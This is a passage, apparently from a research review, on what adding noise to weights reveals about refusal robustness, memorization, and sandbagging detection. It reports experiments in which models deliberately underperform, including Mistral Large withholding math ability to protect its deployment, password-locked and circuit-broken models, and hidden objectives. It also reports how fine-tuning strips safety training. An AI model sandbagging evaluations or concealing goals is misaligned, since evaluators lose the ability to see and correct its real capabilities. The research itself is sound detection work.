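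Depending on only a few tokens may help refusals survive random noise. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests. If the model prefers those words by a large margin, noise has few chances to cause a mistake, whereas it has many in a long program. Once the noise is large enough to change the opening, the rest of the answer may change with it. That would also fit the steep edge of the safety basin, although Qi and colleagues did not test weight noise.

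Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. This cut its rate of harmful continuations from 42.1% to 2.8% when five harmful tokens were supplied. Its safety training also held up better under benign fine-tuning. Safety that extends further into an answer is therefore somewhat more entrenched, although harmful fine-tuning could still undo it.

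Later work has extended safety training further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged curriculum with standard direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. Averaged over three models, the curriculum suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. It also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer.

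A model may also carry information about harm that does not appear in its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless content, more clearly as the answer got longer. The internal signal of harm therefore extended past the opening of the answer, even though safety training had only a shallow effect on what the model wrote.

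### Drift back toward pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for why fine-tuned behaviors are easy to remove. It argues that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to their pretrained behavior after further fine-tuning, and attributes this to pretraining using far more data than alignment.

Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses all its training data. When new data are added, the model's fit to each existing dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 2 trillion tokens and alignment used 200 million, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 10,000 times as much. The theory assumes an idealized model that learns all the data together, so the order of training doesn't matter. In this account, refusals are easy to remove because they were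 learned from little data, and a behavior learned from an equally small dataset early in training would be just as easy to remove.

In one of their experiments, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one consistently produced a lower loss than the reverse. In one comparison, using Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the losses were 0.159 and 0.202, respectively. They take this as evidence that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. However, the earlier version's answers may have been more predictable, which would also lower the loss.

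In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they deteriorated faster during the unsafe training and became less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models approaching their pretrained behavior. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

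Harmful fine-tuning can also make a chat model give harmful answers more often than the pretrained model it was built from. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to nearly 90% of requests after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 68.6% for the pretrained model. The pretrained model follows instructions less reliably, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, the unsafe examples both weakened the chat model's refusals and taught it to comply.

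Fine-tuning on harmless data is a better test of drift, because nothing in the data rewards unsafe answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe the loss of safety from such fine-tuning as a known problem that well-intentioned developers may not notice. The size of the loss varies greatly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training raised the rate in Gemma-1.1-7B only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Drift is evidently not inevitable, even when there is far more pretraining data than alignment data.

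The effect of model size is the strongest sign that random noise can be a misleading test of entrenchment. Chen and colleagues found wider basins in larger Qwen2.5 models and inferred that larger models should resist fine-tuning better. But when Ji and colleagues fine-tuned earlier Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights on unsafe examples, the larger models lost their safety faster. The models and training data differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but together the results suggest that refusals can become more noise-tolerant and less entrenched as models grow. To find out how entrenched a model's refusals are, a developer needs to fine-tune a copy and measure how much training it takes to remove them.

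## Memorized items compared with general skills

A model can memorize material during pretraining or fine-tuning, so we can't determine whether it memorized a behavior just from when it learned it. Adding noise to the weights might still distinguish memorization from general learning, because a memorized answer can depend on details of the weights that don't help with any other input.

Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels. If a photograph of a frog is labeled "truck", the network can reproduce that label only by memorizing it.

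### Curvature around single examples

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss curves around each training image. They changed every pixel by a tiny amount, up or down at random, and recorded how much the slope of the loss changed. They then averaged each image's results over all of training.

The images with the highest curvature were mislabeled, ambiguous or unusual. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled 1% of a set of handwritten digits, nearly all of the mislabeled digits had higher curvature than the correctly labeled ones. The separation was weaker on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With 10% of its labels wrong, a randomly chosen mislabeled image had higher curvature than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one 84.3% of the time.

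This curvature is with respect to the input, so it describes what happens when the image changes and the weights stay fixed, whereas weight noise changes the weights and leaves the image fixed. The two are related, but weight noise also disturbs every layer after the first. The result makes it plausible that memorized examples are fragile under weight noise, but doesn't establish it.

Garg and colleagues also found that the average curvature around training images rose until the network began to overfit, then fell. By that point the network already classified the images correctly, and further training mainly increased its margins. Long training can therefore make a memorized answer more robust without making it more general. Throughout training, the most memorized images still had higher curvature than the average training image.

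### Experiments that added random noise

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, added Gaussian noise to the activations of image classifiers. As the noise increased, networks trained on partly shuffled labels lost training accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. The researchers' explanation is that a memorizing network uses more of its capacity, so random noise is more likely to disrupt a part that affects its output.

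In a similar comparison, *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* reports that, for the same rise in loss, networks trained on random labels tolerated less weight noise relative to the size of their weights than networks trained on true labels. Worst-case sharpness was a less reliable measure because, among smaller networks, those trained on random labels looked flatter. The result for random noise fits Harwani's construction, in which noise scaled to the weights separated memorization from a general rule but absolute noise did not.

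Both experiments compare whole networks, one of which had to memorize much more than the other. *Artificial Neural Variability for Deep Learning* (2020) comes closer to comparing memorized and general learning within one network. It describes an image classifier trained on partly mislabeled data, with random noise in its weights. The classifier's training error stopped falling near the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it learned the correctly labeled images but could not memorize the mislabeled ones under the noise. However, noise during training affects what a network learns, so this result doesn't show how a finished network would respond to noise.

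Lee and Chung (2019), in *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, tried to use the difference between memorized items and general skills to filter out wrong labels. They kept only the training images on which several altered versions of a network all had a low loss. One test used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 60% of its labels randomly changed. Test accuracy was 74.0% when they filtered with a single unaltered network. It was 76.7% when the altered versions came from dropout, which randomly switches off units, and 80.4% when they came from earlier points in training.

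Dropout is the closest of these alterations to random noise, and it helped less. Earlier versions of the network may have worked better because they had not yet memorized the mislabeled images, which networks tend to learn late. If so, part of the gain came from how recently the network had learned those images. The method also worked less well when the wrong labels followed a pattern, with ambiguous images labeled as the class they most resembled, since a network can learn a consistent error much as it learns a rule.

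### Why sharp directions can look flat on average

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorized material in language models' weights. They ranked directions in the weights by the curvature of the loss along each one, averaged over a large sample of text.

Computing the full Hessian is impractical. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, so its Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues instead used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which summarizes the curvature of each weight matrix with two much smaller matrices:

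A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ.

Here a is the vector of activations that enter the weight matrix, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. For the matrix above, A and G together have about 34 million entries, which the researchers estimated from about 20 million tokens. Strictly, K-FAC approximates the Fisher information, which is used here in place of the Hessian.

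The next step is to find the main directions, or eigenvectors, of A and G, each of which has an eigenvalue that measures its strength. Combining an eigenvector u of G with an eigenvector v of A gives uvᵀ, a direction in which the weight matrix can change. The product of their eigenvalues estimates the loss's curvature along that direction. The direction is sharp if inputs often activate v strongly and the loss is sensitive to changes along u.

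Memorized material tends to occupy the flat directions in this ranking, even though the loss on a single memorized item may be very sharp. Suppose a model has seen a million texts and memorized 1,000 of them. The loss on each memorized text has a curvature of 100 along a direction that affects the loss on no other text. A general skill adds a curvature of 1 to the loss on every text, along another direction.

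Averaged over all the texts, the curvature along one memorized text's direction is 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001, while the curvature along the skill's direction is still 1. The memorized text's direction is therefore 10,000 times flatter than the skill's in the average, although for that text alone it is 100 times sharper. Averaging dilutes the curvature along individual directions. Merullo and colleagues say that these directions largely cancel, but curvature in this approximation is never negative, so it can't cancel.

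Dilution leaves the trace unchanged, since the trace of an average Hessian equals the average of the individual traces. With σ = 0.1, the trace formula gives these results for the example:

| | Trace | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| One memorized text | 101 | 0.505 |
| One ordinary text | 1 | 0.005 |
| Average over all texts | 1.1 | 0.0055 |

The loss on the whole collection mostly reflects damage to the general skill, because the memorized texts add only a tenth to that damage. But a single memorized text, tested on its own, is about 100 times as fragile as an ordinary one. Any claim that memorized material is fragile or robust therefore needs to specify whether it refers to one item, one direction or an average over many items.

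### What happens without the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues first checked that memorized text uses the flat directions. They measured responses in OLMo-2 7B at the input to the MLP in layer 22, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

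They then edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They kept just enough of the sharpest directions to account for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. For example, if G had eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A had 3 and 1, the four products would be 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60% of the total, so the edit would keep that direction and remove the other three.

Given 64 tokens of a memorized passage, the model could recite the next 48 for nearly all the passages in a test set before the edit, but for only 3.4% afterwards. It still predicted ordinary text fairly well, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8. In the 1-billion-weight version, recitation fell from 98.5% to 2.8%. The edit harmed the larger model's other abilities to very different degrees.

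| Task | Share of original score kept | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4%, 81.2% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a source: 76.0%, 72.0% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% | TriviaQA without a source: 78.0%, 64.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5%, 44.7% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% | Ends of famous quotations: 99.9%, 16.1% |

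The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, which is surprising because the ability to work out new sums is a general skill. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may need directions that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, the edit separates narrowly used mechanisms from widely used ones, and memorization is only one example of narrow use.

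The results for facts fit that explanation. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The ordering of facts by frequency is approximate because it comes from a model trained on different data. Averaging would produce this pattern because, in the earlier example, a fact that 10,000 texts relied on would have an average curvature of 1, the same as the general skill.

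Recitation is also an unusually strict test. If the edited model got each token right 93% of the time, it would recite 48 tokens perfectly only about 3% of the time. That strictness can't explain the whole drop, though. The quotation test required only eight tokens, so a score of 16.1% implies that the model got each token right only about 80% of the time.

Curvature may not be essential to the result either. Merullo and colleagues also used singular value decomposition, which uses no information about the loss, to remove the smallest components of one layer's matrices. Recitation fell to 3.0% for the passages and 17.5% for the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. The curvature method did clearly better on quotations in the 1-billion-weight model, where it reduced recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for singular value decomposition.

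*CrispEdit* (2026) instead uses K-FAC to confine edits to low-curvature directions, so that they do less harm to a model's existing abilities. The losses in arithmetic and rare facts suggest that some of what a model has learned depends on low-curvature directions. An edit that does little harm on average could therefore still damage a few specific items.

### A comparison using exact curvature

Bernstein and colleagues tested the same idea on small networks, where they could compute each layer's Fisher information exactly. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorize. They then kept only the sharpest directions of one layer at a time.

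In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions was enough for nearly full accuracy on the photographs, while accuracy on the memorized images stayed below 30%. This agrees with the findings of Merullo and colleagues. But in the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no cutoff separated them.

The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. Across the whole network, the sharpest directions favored the true labels only when the researchers computed the Fisher information from correctly labeled images. When they included the mislabeled ones, the separation disappeared overall, although it remained in some individual layers. In the first layer, the random images had contributed mostly to the flat directions, but the mislabeled photographs contributed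 in the same proportion to sharp and flat directions. The simple averaging account does not predict this. One possible reason is that the network processes a mislabeled photograph much like any other.

Bernstein and colleagues also removed the sharpest directions for one image at a time, and memorized images were more likely than ordinary ones to lose their trained label. This result also suggests that single memorized items are fragile, and the experiment is closer to the weight noise test than Garg and colleagues' measurement because it changes the weights. But the directions for different random images partly overlapped. Removing nine directions for one random image reduced accuracy on the whole set of random images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%.

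A simple linear model in the same paper suggests why removing flat directions also harms useful knowledge. It has n training examples, r real features and d irrelevant features with a variance of 1. A real feature stands out from the irrelevant ones only if its variance is above

1 + √(d/(n − r)).

With d = 100 and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. A real feature with variance 1.2 would mix with the irrelevant ones, so removing the flat directions would remove part of it too. A language model may lose rare facts in a similar way.

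In another experiment, a small transformer had to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. It first learned to handle new rules, then memorized the rules in its training data and got worse at new ones. Keeping only the sharpest directions in one MLP recovered about half of the lost performance. The transformer learned the memorized solution second, the reverse of the order in grokking, so the result could be due to memorization, recency, or both.

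### From removing directions to adding noise

The edits by Merullo and colleagues and by Bernstein and colleagues erase what the weights hold along flat directions and leave the sharp directions alone. Neither group added random noise, which disturbs both and, for changes of equal size, does more damage along the sharp ones. A general skill that survives the edits could therefore still fail under noise. The edits can also move the weights a long way, whereas curvature describes only the effect of small changes.

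The curvature results suggest that noise should disrupt a single memorized item before a general skill, but differences in margin could reverse that order. A model that recites a passage perfectly may give each correct token a very high probability, so the recitation may survive noise that changes the model's answer to a difficult logic question.

Memorized items may also depend on general skills. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that small models that had memorized wrong answers to four-digit additions still used their general addition mechanism when producing those answers. Noise can make such an item fail by damaging either the general mechanism or the part specific to the item, so the item may fail at a lower noise level than the general skill even if both parts are equally robust.

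Text that language models memorize may also differ from mislabeled images. According to *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), such text is neither rare nor noisy, and memorizing it is entangled with general language modeling. Results from mislabeled images may therefore exaggerate how easily noise separates memorized text from general skills.

A more direct test would add noise to a language model's weights and compare its performance on memorized passages and similar passages it had not memorized. Researchers could match the two sets by the model's margins before noise was added, and measure the loss on each token with the correct preceding text supplied, so that early mistakes don't spread. They would also need to report results for each passage, because an average over ordinary text could hide that the model had forgotten almost everything it had memorized.

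## Using noise to reveal capabilities a model withholds

Noise can raise a sandbagging model's score if the noise disables whatever suppresses an ability but leaves some of the ability intact. Evaluators would like to use such rises to detect sandbagging, because a model that hides a dangerous capability could pass a safety evaluation it should fail.

### Why noise might break the suppression

Sandbagging takes more steps than answering honestly, so noise can disrupt it at more points. Besides working out an answer, a sandbagging model must detect that it should do badly and change its answer accordingly. It often needs to know the right answer too, since a model can score well below 25% on four-option questions only by avoiding correct options.

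The effect on the score is easy to calculate. If the suppression still works on a share s of the questions, the score is

score = s·w + (1 − s)·a,

where w is the accuracy on those questions and a is the accuracy on the rest. Take a model that scores 10% when it sandbags and 80% when it tries. If noise disables the suppression on half the questions and lowers the model's honest accuracy to 50%, the score triples to 30%. In this example the noise has also destroyed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. A rise in score therefore does not prove that the suppression was more fragile than the ability.

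In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) found direct evidence of an extra process. They made three models with 7 to 8 billion weights sandbag on science questions, using four methods: a prompt, fine-tuning with a password, reinforcement learning, and circuit breaking. Circuit breaking here is further training that pushes a password-locked model's activations away from their original values whenever the password is absent.

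For each model, the researchers took the difference between its average activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, and used this difference to define an axis. They then ran the sandbagging model and reset its activations along this axis to the honest value at a single layer. With the first three methods, this restored the full capability in 28 of 33 runs, and the median run recovered 96% of the lost accuracy. In their account, early layers add a signal along the axis and a later layer uses it when choosing an answer.

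When suppression depends on one signal, noise could plausibly disable it by disrupting that signal. But Tan and colleagues did not test noise, and a strong signal might survive a lot of it. In the circuit-broken models, no single-layer edit worked, because the training had spread the suppression over many layers.

### The original experiments

Tice and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They drew new noise at every step and ran the sweep with five seeds, so a full test covered about 500 noised copies of a model. They summarized each test with the improvement ratio, which is the best noised score divided by the clean score. This ratio can slightly exceed 1 by chance alone.

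For the larger experiments they added noise through LoRA adapters, which run faster. At rank r, the noise in each of an adapter's two matrices had a standard deviation of

σ_LoRA = r^(1/4) · √σ.

Multiplying two such noise matrices gives changes with a standard deviation of rσ, or 8σ at the paper's rank of 8, before any scaling by the LoRA software. The formula is therefore more a convention than an exact conversion, but the two methods gave similar results on Llama-3-8B.

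In the simplest setting, a prompt instructed the model to do badly. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were told to get about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions wrong, as a random guesser would. The Phi-3 models were told to get the vast majority wrong and that the future of humanity depended on it. The table gives representative results. AI2 is a set of grade-school science questions, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.

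| Model | Test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | Prompt | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| Mistral-7B | AI2 | Prompt | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3-medium | AI2 | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
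| Mistral Large | GSM8K | Incentive in a document | 1.08 | 1.52 |

In all 21 combinations of a prompted model and a test, the sandbagging ratio was higher than the honest one, with a median of about 1.8. The lowest sandbagging ratio, 1.18, was only just above the highest honest ratio, 1.14.

Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.3 is high largely because its clean score was low. No score can exceed 100%, so the clean score was at most about 9.7%. A rise from 7% to 72% and a rise from 2% to 21% would both give a ratio of about 10.3. The first would reveal a great deal of hidden ability, but the second would reveal none, because guessing scores 25%. Evaluators therefore need to see both scores as well as the ratio.

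A control experiment provides better evidence that noise recovers real ability. Tice and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to answer at most x% of the AI2 questions correctly and varied only x. The model's score followed the limit up to about 75%, the most it could score without a limit. Noise raised the score by more than 10% at every limit they tried below 70%. At limits of 50% and 60%, random answers would have lowered the score, so the noise must have recovered correct answers the model had been withholding.

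Both password-locked models also improved without their passwords, but hardly improved with them. The ratio of 5.0 for DeepSeek-Math-7B had a standard error of 1.67, so the outcome varied widely from test to test. Its lock made it imitate a much weaker model. If that lowered its score without noise to 3%, a score of only 15% with noise would give a ratio of 5.

### A model that nobody told to underperform

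The most realistic experiment used Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights. The researchers instructed the model to do as well as possible on mathematics problems. They then had it read a note in which its developers threatened to erase its knowledge of arithmetic and never deploy it if it scored above 5% on the subject. With this note, the model solved 66.6% of 30 GSM8K problems, while two of its noised copies solved all 30. When the developers instead threatened further training for a score below 95%, the improvement ratio was only about 1.08.

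The perfect scores are unlikely to be luck. A copy whose true accuracy was still two thirds would solve all 30 problems about once in 190,000 attempts. The evidence that the copies recovered completely is weaker, since a copy with a true accuracy of 93% would get a perfect score about one time in nine.

Before giving wrong answers, Mistral Large wrote in its reasoning that a correct answer might put its deployment at risk. The two noised copies with perfect scores never mentioned this incentive and simply solved the problems, which suggests that the noise disrupted the reasoning about the incentive.

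This is still a single case, without error bars, because repeating the experiment would have cost too much. The sandbagging was also easy to stop without noise, since removing a phrase about someone monitoring the answers from the prompt restored full performance.

### Turning the ratio into a detector

Tice and colleagues trained a classifier built from small decision trees to recognize sandbagging from the improvement ratio alone. They always tested it on a model left out of its training, and it was right 96.2% of the time. A simpler linear classifier reached 86.7%. With one seed per test instead of five, the tree-based classifier's accuracy fell to 84.6%.

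About half of the cases in this experiment were sandbagging models, probably a far higher share than an evaluator would meet in practice. If only one model in 100 sandbagged, and the classifier made errors equally often on both kinds of model, about four out of five alarms would be false. The researchers also measured accuracy only on the ways of inducing sandbagging that they tried, most of which were prompts.

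### What changed in a small replication

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* repeated the prompted experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ten seeds and five noise levels. With some seeds, the sandbagging model regained its ability to solve grade-school math problems.

This small model mostly sandbagged by skipping its reasoning and guessing a number. The accuracy of its noised copies was closely tied to how often their responses opened with the final answer. Under an honest prompt, the model rarely skipped its reasoning, whatever the noise. The noise therefore only had to change how the response began so that the model could work step by step as usual. Refusals in chat models similarly depend on their opening words.

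Weak noise sometimes lowered the sandbagging model's score, while stronger noise of the same kind raised it. An evaluator who tried only one noise level could therefore miss the effect. Some responses also reasoned at length but contained one mistake. For instance, in a problem about a monster that eats a shipload of people every hundred years, the model calculated as if the monster ate a shipload every year. It is hard to tell whether such a mistake is deliberate, especially in a model with only 1.5 billion weights.

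### Average results instead of the best copy

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared weight noise with other ways to recover hidden ability. They tuned each method on 400 questions and reported its average accuracy over five trials on different questions. This avoids judging a method by one copy of the model that happened to score well. The table shows their MMLU results for models prompted to answer incorrectly.

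| Model | Sandbagging score | With weight noise | After LoRA fine-tuning on four correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 60.1% |

Noise revealed withheld capabilities about as well as fine-tuning did for Qwen3-32B, less well for two other models, and not at all for GPT-OSS-20B. The results for Llama-3.3-70B had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across trials, so they depended heavily on the particular noise sampled. On the hazardous-knowledge questions, noise raised that model's average score from 14.5% to 24.7%, which is no better than guessing.

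Noise helped even less when the suppression was trained into the weights. Two password-locked Mistral models scored about 16% with noise, but more than 50% when Niyigaba and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt. Two circuit-broken models scored almost zero with noise. That fits the finding that circuit breaking spreads the suppression over many layers, although a score of zero could also mean that the noised models stopped giving readable answers.

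These results are less favorable than the ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 in the original experiments. The locks were different, and an average over trials is always lower than the best copy's score. An evaluator who can check answers might still find one good copy useful, even if most copies are poor.

### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a tougher test with its collaborators (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained each model.

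The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, both started as Llama-3.3-70B, and each had a secret password that restored its abilities. Cedar imitated the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B on many kinds of task. The red team trained it to match the weaker model's probabilities for every next token, so its mistakes looked natural. Oak underperformed only on computer-security challenges in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two once the rules allowed it to train the models.

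The blue team did not use noise during the game. The researchers tried low-rank noise afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They first confirmed that it worked on models prompted to sandbag, where the improvement ratio was typically about 2.

The effect was much smaller on Cedar and Oak. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied too much to identify individual cases of sandbagging. Noise also tended to improve the models' performance when the researchers supplied the password, even though the models were then no longer sandbagging.

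Part of the contrast with prompted models comes from how much performance each model had to recover. On the five tasks where the password raised Cedar's or Oak's score by at least five percentage points, it multiplied the score by about 1.5 on average. Complete recovery through noise would therefore have produced a ratio near 1.5, not 2, but the measured average is still well below 1.5.

Taylor and colleagues also compared the ratio with how far each model's score had dropped below that of the original Llama-3.3-70B. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was similar with and without the password. They infer that noise detects underperformance whether or not it is deliberate. Some of this correlation is built into the calculation, because a low clean score increases both the drop and, for the same gain, the ratio. But the inference fits Oak's results, since noise improved its scores on two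 tests where the red team had not meant it to sandbag. The fine-tuning may have accidentally harmed its performance on those tests.

### What one demonstration recovered

Training was far more effective than noise. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the model for up to 64 passes on one correct solution written by a stronger model, and kept the version with the highest score.

| Model and task | Original score | With password | After training on one demonstration |
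|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar, expert science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Cedar, security challenges (Intercode CTF) | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Oak, security challenges (Intercode CTF) | 28% | 41% | 64% |

In every row, the models did better after training than they did with the password, so training must have done more than remove the sandbagging. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, and a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Honest models also improved. One went from 55% to 65% on the expert science questions, which made it look like a sandbagger. A large gain after training therefore doesn't prove sandbagging either, but an evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do may not need proof.

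Noise came closest to these results with Cedar on the first two tasks in the table, where the ratio reached 1.25. The password's effect corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2 on both, so the best noised copies seem to have recovered everything Cedar was withholding. But these are the best copies on the most favorable tasks, and an evaluator could not have known in advance which copies and tasks those would be.

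Unlike training on demonstrations, adding noise doesn't require a correct solution. Training Oak on other kinds of task did not improve its score on security challenges, so the demonstrations have to match the capability the model is hiding. For some dangerous capabilities, evaluators may have no suitable demonstration, or may not guess which task to demonstrate.

Adding noise requires access to the weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out, so an outside evaluator who can only send a model questions cannot use the method. For those with access, Tice and colleagues released a version for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The computing for all their experiments cost about $2,600, but long tasks that a model performs with tools would cost much more, because each noised copy has to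 attempt them again.

### Noise in the activations

Researchers have also tried to draw out hidden information by adding noise to a model's activations, a method they call fuzzing. The name comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program random inputs to see whether it does anything unexpected.

One such attempt followed an earlier auditing game, which inspired the one Taylor and colleagues ran. The model in that earlier game had a hidden objective and had been further trained not to reveal anything about it. The researchers asked the model to explain its odd behavior while adding the same random vector to its middle-layer activations at every token. At the best noise strength, the model revealed the objective in about 0.7% of its answers, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise.

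That is roughly a fivefold increase, but from a very low base. An investigator would expect about two disclosures in 300 answers with noise, and the same number in 1,400 ordinary answers if the rate without noise was 0.15%. The investigator would also have to recognize the true disclosures among hundreds of false or confused answers.

Another set of fuzzing experiments had more success with concealment that models had not been trained to do. In one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given a series of solved questions in which a small square marked every correct option. On a new question, it picked whichever option had the square, but rarely mentioned the square when asked for its reasons. Noise made it mention the square more often. Noised copies never mentioned a square when the prompt had none, so the mentions were not just random.

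Noise also helped the same model when its prompt told it to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes. The benefit was clear when the model had to answer immediately but only moderate when it could reason first, partly because it often ignored the instruction and solved the problem properly.

Noise worked much less well on a password-locked DeepSeek-Math-7B. On 32 competition mathematics problems, it gave no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the model sampled its tokens instead, even the best of 100 noise vectors gave only a small improvement. The experimenter then tried to amplify these gains by training the model on correct answers it had produced under noise, but found that the noise never really helped. A vector found by optimization did raise performance on similar problems, from 3% to 23%, so a useful direction existed,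 but random noise was unlikely to come close to it.

Weight noise had done better on a locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B in the original experiments. But those experiments used the easier GSM8K problems, and adding noise to every weight can disturb suppression at any layer.

### Reflexes and reasoning

One of the researchers who tried noise on the model with a hidden objective suggested that the result was disappointing because noise may do less to a model that has learned to avoid a subject automatically than to one that works out, while answering, that it should conceal something. Similarly, a drunk person keeps most reflexes but struggles to carry out a plan with several steps. The model in that experiment had been trained to avoid a subject automatically. Taylor and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own models, which may have learned to imitate a weaker model by reflex,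 without representing why they were underperforming.

Mistral Large fits this explanation best. It reasoned explicitly about the consequences of a high score, while the noised copies that answered everything correctly did not. The weak effects on Cedar, Oak and the other trained models also fit.

Other results fit less well. The two password-locked models in the original experiments had also learned their suppression through training, yet their ratios were higher than those of most prompted models. Many of the prompted models had to answer with a single letter, so any reasoning about whether to sandbag had to happen within the computation of one token. The small Qwen model mostly sandbagged by leaving out its reasoning.

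Evidence from inside the model also gives little support to a sharp division between prompted and fine-tuned sandbagging. Tan and colleagues could usually undo both with the same kind of edit at a single layer. If one were a reasoned plan and the other a reflex, we might expect them to differ more inside the model. Their signals could still differ in strength, which would affect how much noise each withstands.

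### Whether the difference reflects depth

Prompted sandbagging is shallow in the sense that a prompt changes no weights and its effect ends when someone removes it. But noise on a prompted model disrupts instruction-following, an older and more general skill, so a large improvement ratio is not evidence that prompted sandbagging was learned less deeply than trained sandbagging.

Cedar and Oak are more informative because their sandbagging was learned, and was among the last things they learned. If the most recent behaviors were the most fragile, noise should have removed the sandbagging and left older abilities largely intact, but in most cases it did not. Training on one correct solution did remove the sandbagging, so it usually survived noise even though it was both recent and easy to train away, as refusals in chat models can be.

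Prompted and trained models are also hard to compare because the experiments used different models, tasks and kinds of noise, and the scores without noise left different amounts of room for improvement. Some prompted models scored below chance, so even random answers would have raised their scores, whereas the trained models usually imitated a weaker model answering as well as it could and would have scored lower with random answers.

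A fairer experiment would use two copies of one model, one prompted to sandbag and the other fine-tuned to give the same answers without the prompt. Both copies would then withhold the same ability and start from the same score. Researchers would add identical noise to both and count how many withheld answers each copy recovered on questions not used to choose the noise. If the fine-tuned copy recovered fewer, training would have made the suppression more robust. Researchers could repeat the comparison with models that write out their reasons for underperforming and models that don't, to distinguish reasoned sandbagging from automatic sandbagging.

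## When random noise improves models that withhold nothing

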